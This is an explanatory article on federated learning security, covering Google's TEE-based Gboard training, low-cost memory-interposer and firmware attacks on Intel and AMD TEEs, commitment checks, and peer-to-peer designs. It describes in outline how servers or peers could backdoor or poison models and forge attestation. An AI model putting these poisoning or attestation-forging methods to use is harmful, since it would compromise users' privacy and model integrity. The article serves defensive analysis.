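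The key service also limits how often a program can use the data. If the operator could run the same program nine times with fresh noise, averaging the results would cut the noise to a third. Restarting after a crash creates a similar risk. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It can resume from round 200 or later, but not from round 199, because it would then release a second version of round 200's model with different noise.

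Phones also check that the key service's code and the access policy appear in Rekor, a public log run by an independent non-profit organisation. Operators can add entries to the log but cannot remove them unnoticed. Google therefore can't give one phone a special policy without leaving a public trace, but someone still has to read the log and the code to detect cheating. Phones could also require an independent auditor's signature, though *Confidential Federated Computations* says that Google's production system did not yet do so.

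### What Google's system changes

Google first used the system in 2025 to find new words for Gboard. Google Research reports that it found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, with an ε of ln(3), or about 1.1, per device per week. Google then used the system to analyse how people use AI features in its Recorder app, as Google Research describes in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*. It later used the system to train Gboard's language models.

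Training no longer depends on phones being available at the right moment. For a Japanese model, the older system used data from only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones in 38 days. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months. However, Daly and colleagues have so far trained models with at most 10 million parameters, and much larger ones may need protected graphics processors.

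The attested program adds all the noise itself, so fake participants don't weaken privacy the way they do with distributed noise. A real phone gets the full differential privacy guarantee even if every other upload is fake.

The new design should also make poisoning harder, although Google built it for privacy. A malicious phone can no longer write an update directly, so an attacker can only poison the data, which took far more attackers in the earlier word-prediction experiment. But the phones themselves don't prove what code they run, so an attacker can still upload invented text or create fake phones.

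Intel's OpenFL puts TEEs on the participants' machines as well. The server can then check that each participant ran the agreed training program before accepting its update. Participants can still poison the model by training on false data, and the approach requires suitable processors, which most phones lack.

### Attacks on the hardware

*Confidential Federated Computations* excludes physical attacks from its threat model, partly because they require "a very high degree of sophistication". That reason has become much weaker since 2024. Several attacks now use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module. KU Leuven puts the cost of Battering RAM's interposer at under 50 euros, and SecurityWeek puts TEE.fail's at under $1,000. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists parts costing $159.

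| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | An interposer on older DDR4 memory | Secrets from Intel SGX, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | An interposer on DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | An interposer on current DDR5 memory | Keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases attestation keys |
| DDRop, 2026 | An interposer on DDR5 memory and control of the host software | Access to protected memory and forged attestation on Intel TDX |
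| Mior, 2026 | Control of the host software and BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card | Access to protected memory and forged attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
| Skyfall, 2026 | Control of the host software | Some data from inside AMD's protected virtual machines |

Google's training system uses AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, the two technologies that the newer attacks target.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way these processors encrypt memory. As long as the key doesn't change, the same value at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. An attacker who learns that a 0 at some address appears as 83 and a 1 as 27 can then recognise later 0s and 1s at that address without knowing the key.

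DDRop instead uses the interposer to discard writes. If the processor replaces a 4 with a 7, it later reads the old 4 as if it were current. The encryption doesn't reveal this because the old value still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to make a backdoored virtual machine report the hash of a trusted one.

The Mior attack needs no interposer. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), an AMD security processor fills in a table at start-up that records who owns each page of memory. Researchers at ETH Zurich diverted these writes to a graphics card they controlled. They believe the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return the expected ones. Part of the real table stayed empty, so the host software could rewrite the memory protections. The researchers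 could then read and change protected memory in all 1,000 attempts, although they tested only one processor.

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can run code other than what was published and still forge a report containing the published hashes. Those hashes match the public log, so a phone would encrypt its data for the attacker.

### What manufacturers and operators can fix

AMD has issued firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. It planned to send server makers platform updates for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Google's access policies can set a minimum firmware version, so the key service can refuse machines that lack the fixes. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract a root secret from AMD's older EPYC Milan chips using only software. The chip derives its signing keys for different firmware versions from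 that secret, so an attacker could make an outdated machine appear up to date.

The physical attacks are harder to fix. Intel (2025) says its memory encryption is not designed to protect against them, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel recommends a stronger integrity mode against Battering RAM, but DDRop can forge the attestation of an attacker's own virtual machine even in that mode. An older Intel design changed the encryption with every write and resisted these attacks. According to *TEE Anchor*, Intel discontinued it partly because it was slow.

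It would help to know where a machine is and who guards it, but ordinary attestation doesn't establish this. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes how an attacker can divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one without the user noticing. Intel suggests that owners identify the machines they control during attestation, and *TEE Anchor* proposes endorsements by organisations. For Gboard, however, an endorsement from Google would again require some of the trust in Google that the hardware was meant to replace.

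TEEs therefore protect data well from an employee who can read the server's storage but cannot alter its machines. They protect it less well from a company determined to cheat, because the company controls the building, the BIOS and the host software. A breach would also expose more than in the older system, because uploads now contain training examples instead of updates. Google limits the damage by deleting decryption keys after a fixed period, such as 30 days, but this doesn't help if an attacker has already copied the keys.

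Google has started to add a layer of cryptographic protection to TEEs. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a system for measuring how well Android's safety features work. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and a small committee of phones helps the server decrypt only the noisy total. This happens inside a TEE, but individual data stay encrypted there, so an attacker who breaks the hardware would still have to defeat the cryptography. Because individual contributions stay encrypted, the program can no longer compare them to find a poisoned one.

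### Checking the sum and the model

Participants can also check the server's arithmetic without special hardware by publishing the same kind of commitments as in the proofs of update size. In the earlier example, where G was 2 and H was 3, the commitments to 3 and 5 had a product of 2 modulo 23.

The server must then publish the total of the values, 8, and the total of the random numbers, 6. Anyone can calculate 2⁸ × 3⁶ modulo 23 and confirm that it is 2. If the server claimed a total of 9, the result would be 4 and the participants would know the sum was wrong.

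If a public log also records the model before each round, participants can add the verified sum themselves and check that they received the right new model. They would then notice if the server fine-tuned the final model to insert advertising, as in the attack by Zhu and colleagues. The log would also stop the server from sending one participant a normal model and the others an altered one. It wouldn't reveal tampering if everyone received the same altered model, but it would preserve the evidence for experts to examine.

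A correct sum can still contain a poisoned update. The server could create a fake participant, submit its own backdoor as that participant's update and still prove that it added everything correctly. The system therefore also needs to check participants' identities and limit the size of their updates. Proving that the server computed a median or ran Krum correctly is harder than proving a sum, because multiplying commitments only produces a commitment to the sum of the hidden values.

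### Training without a central server

In peer-to-peer training, participants exchange models directly with a few others, called their neighbours. Li and colleagues give the usual averaging rule:

participant i's new model = sum of (A_ij × participant j's model)

The sum covers participant i and its neighbours, and A_ij is the weight that i gives to j. Repeated exchanges bring everyone's models closer together. No single machine can stop the training or corrupt everyone's model at once, but learning tends to be slower and communication more complicated.

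Participants' models are still visible to others when there is no server. A participant with ten neighbours sends its model to ten parties instead of one. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2023) concludes that this gives ordinary participants powers that only the server would have in a centralised system.

Suppose participant V's model is the single number 10, and V averages it equally with the models of two neighbours, B and M. B sends 12. If M knows both numbers, it can send 98, which makes V's new model (10 + 12 + 98) / 3 = 40. M can set V's model to any other value in the same way, including parameters designed to isolate a record. If V then trains and sends out 39.5, M knows that V's update was −0.5.

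Secure aggregation within each neighbourhood doesn't reliably hide individual models, because colluding participants in overlapping neighbourhoods can subtract one total from another to isolate a single model. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso argue that, with existing protections, a configuration is private only if every participant connects to every other. For 1,000 participants, this means 499,500 connections.

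Li and colleagues argue that the training protocol matters as much as the network. In joint optimisation, participants solve one shared problem by exchanging helper values, rather than training first and averaging afterwards. Each participant's next model depends on the values it receives.

This offers no protection from a central server. In one version, the server sends a value z, and the participant finds the model w that minimises

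its own error + (w − z)² / (2γ)

The participant then returns 2w − z. Suppose z is 10, γ is 1 and the participant finds w = 9, so it returns 8. The server averages 8 and 10 to get w. The participant's gradient at the minimum must equal (z − w)/γ, so the server also learns that the gradient is 1.

Without a server, the result depends on values from several neighbours. If one honest neighbour's value stays secret, the other neighbours can't solve for the gradient. They might learn that the gradient is 7 minus an unknown number. From later messages, they may learn that it fell by 0.4 between two rounds, but not whether it fell from 5 to 4.6 or from 2 to 1.6. *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that such protocols leak no more than centralised training in which the server sees individual gradients.

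These findings are compatible because they concern different protocols. The proof doesn't show an advantage over a server that uses secure aggregation, and a participant has no protection if all its neighbours collude. Li and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have done very little work on joint optimisation in decentralised federated learning.

Peer-to-peer training can also make poisoning easier, because each participant sees too few models to judge what is normal. In a network of 1,000 participants where 10 per cent are malicious and everyone has three random neighbours, about 28 participants will have mostly malicious neighbours and could then pass on the damage.

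Blockchain designs replace the server with a record that many machines maintain together. In a typical version, a changing committee of participants tests the updates on its own data, votes on which to accept and records the outcome. If 10 per cent of participants are malicious and each round has a random committee of five, attackers have a majority in about 0.9 per cent of rounds. Over 500 rounds, they will almost certainly have a majority at least once. With 25 members, the chance falls to about one in six million per round, but 25 parties may see every update. If the blockchain stores the updates themselves, future attackers can study them too.

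A hierarchy of servers is a less radical change. Zhao and colleagues describe systems in which local servers combine updates before passing them to a central one. The central server no longer receives individual updates, but each local server still does.

### Contracts, audits and data protection law

Hospitals and banks can sign contracts with known partners, which isn't possible when the participants are anonymous phones. A contract can specify who may join, which keys belong to them, how many local training steps they take and who may see individual updates. It can also require independent audits of the server and the participants.

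Contracts mainly deter attacks, and they work only if someone can prove a breach. Secure aggregation makes this difficult because it hides which hospital sent a harmful update. If hospitals log commitments to their updates, an auditor can later require a suspected hospital to reveal its update, then repeat the training on that hospital's stored records. This could expose a fabricated update, and the auditor could also look for mislabelled records. But hospitals must keep the data and settings from every round, and the auditor gains access to patient records.

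The threat of expulsion or damages is also more likely to deter a hospital than an employee secretly tampering with its software. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations that jointly decide how to process personal data must agree on their responsibilities. If several are responsible for the same harm, a victim can claim full compensation from any of them, and that organisation can then recover the others' shares. A hospital could therefore have to pay for a breach that was largely the server operator's fault, so it has a reason to check the operator's security before joining.

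These duties apply to the updates only if the updates count as personal data. Under the GDPR, that depends on whether someone could identify a person from them by means they are reasonably likely to use. In its 2023 guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office warns that the information shared in federated learning can indirectly expose training data, and it recommends additional protections. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024* takes a similar case-by-case approach to finished models. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting or obtaining personal data used to train it is insignificant.

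By this reasoning, a gradient from one step on a single patient's record would probably be personal data, because the server may be able to recover the record by division, while a noisy total from thousands of participants is much more likely to count as anonymous. A consortium can't assume that its updates fall outside the law just because the original records never leave the hospitals.

Hospitals can combine contracts with encryption, but how much computation the encryption adds depends on how their data are divided. Zorz (2026), in *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem*, reports on a doctoral project that simulated several hospitals with about 21,800 heart recordings. Encrypting the exchanged values added about 30 per cent to the computation when each hospital had different patients but the same kinds of measurements, about 450 per cent when hospitals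 held different information about the same patients, and up to 1,200 per cent in the most complicated arrangement. The encryption protected individual contributions only from a server that followed the protocol, so the hospitals would still need another way to hold a malicious server to account.
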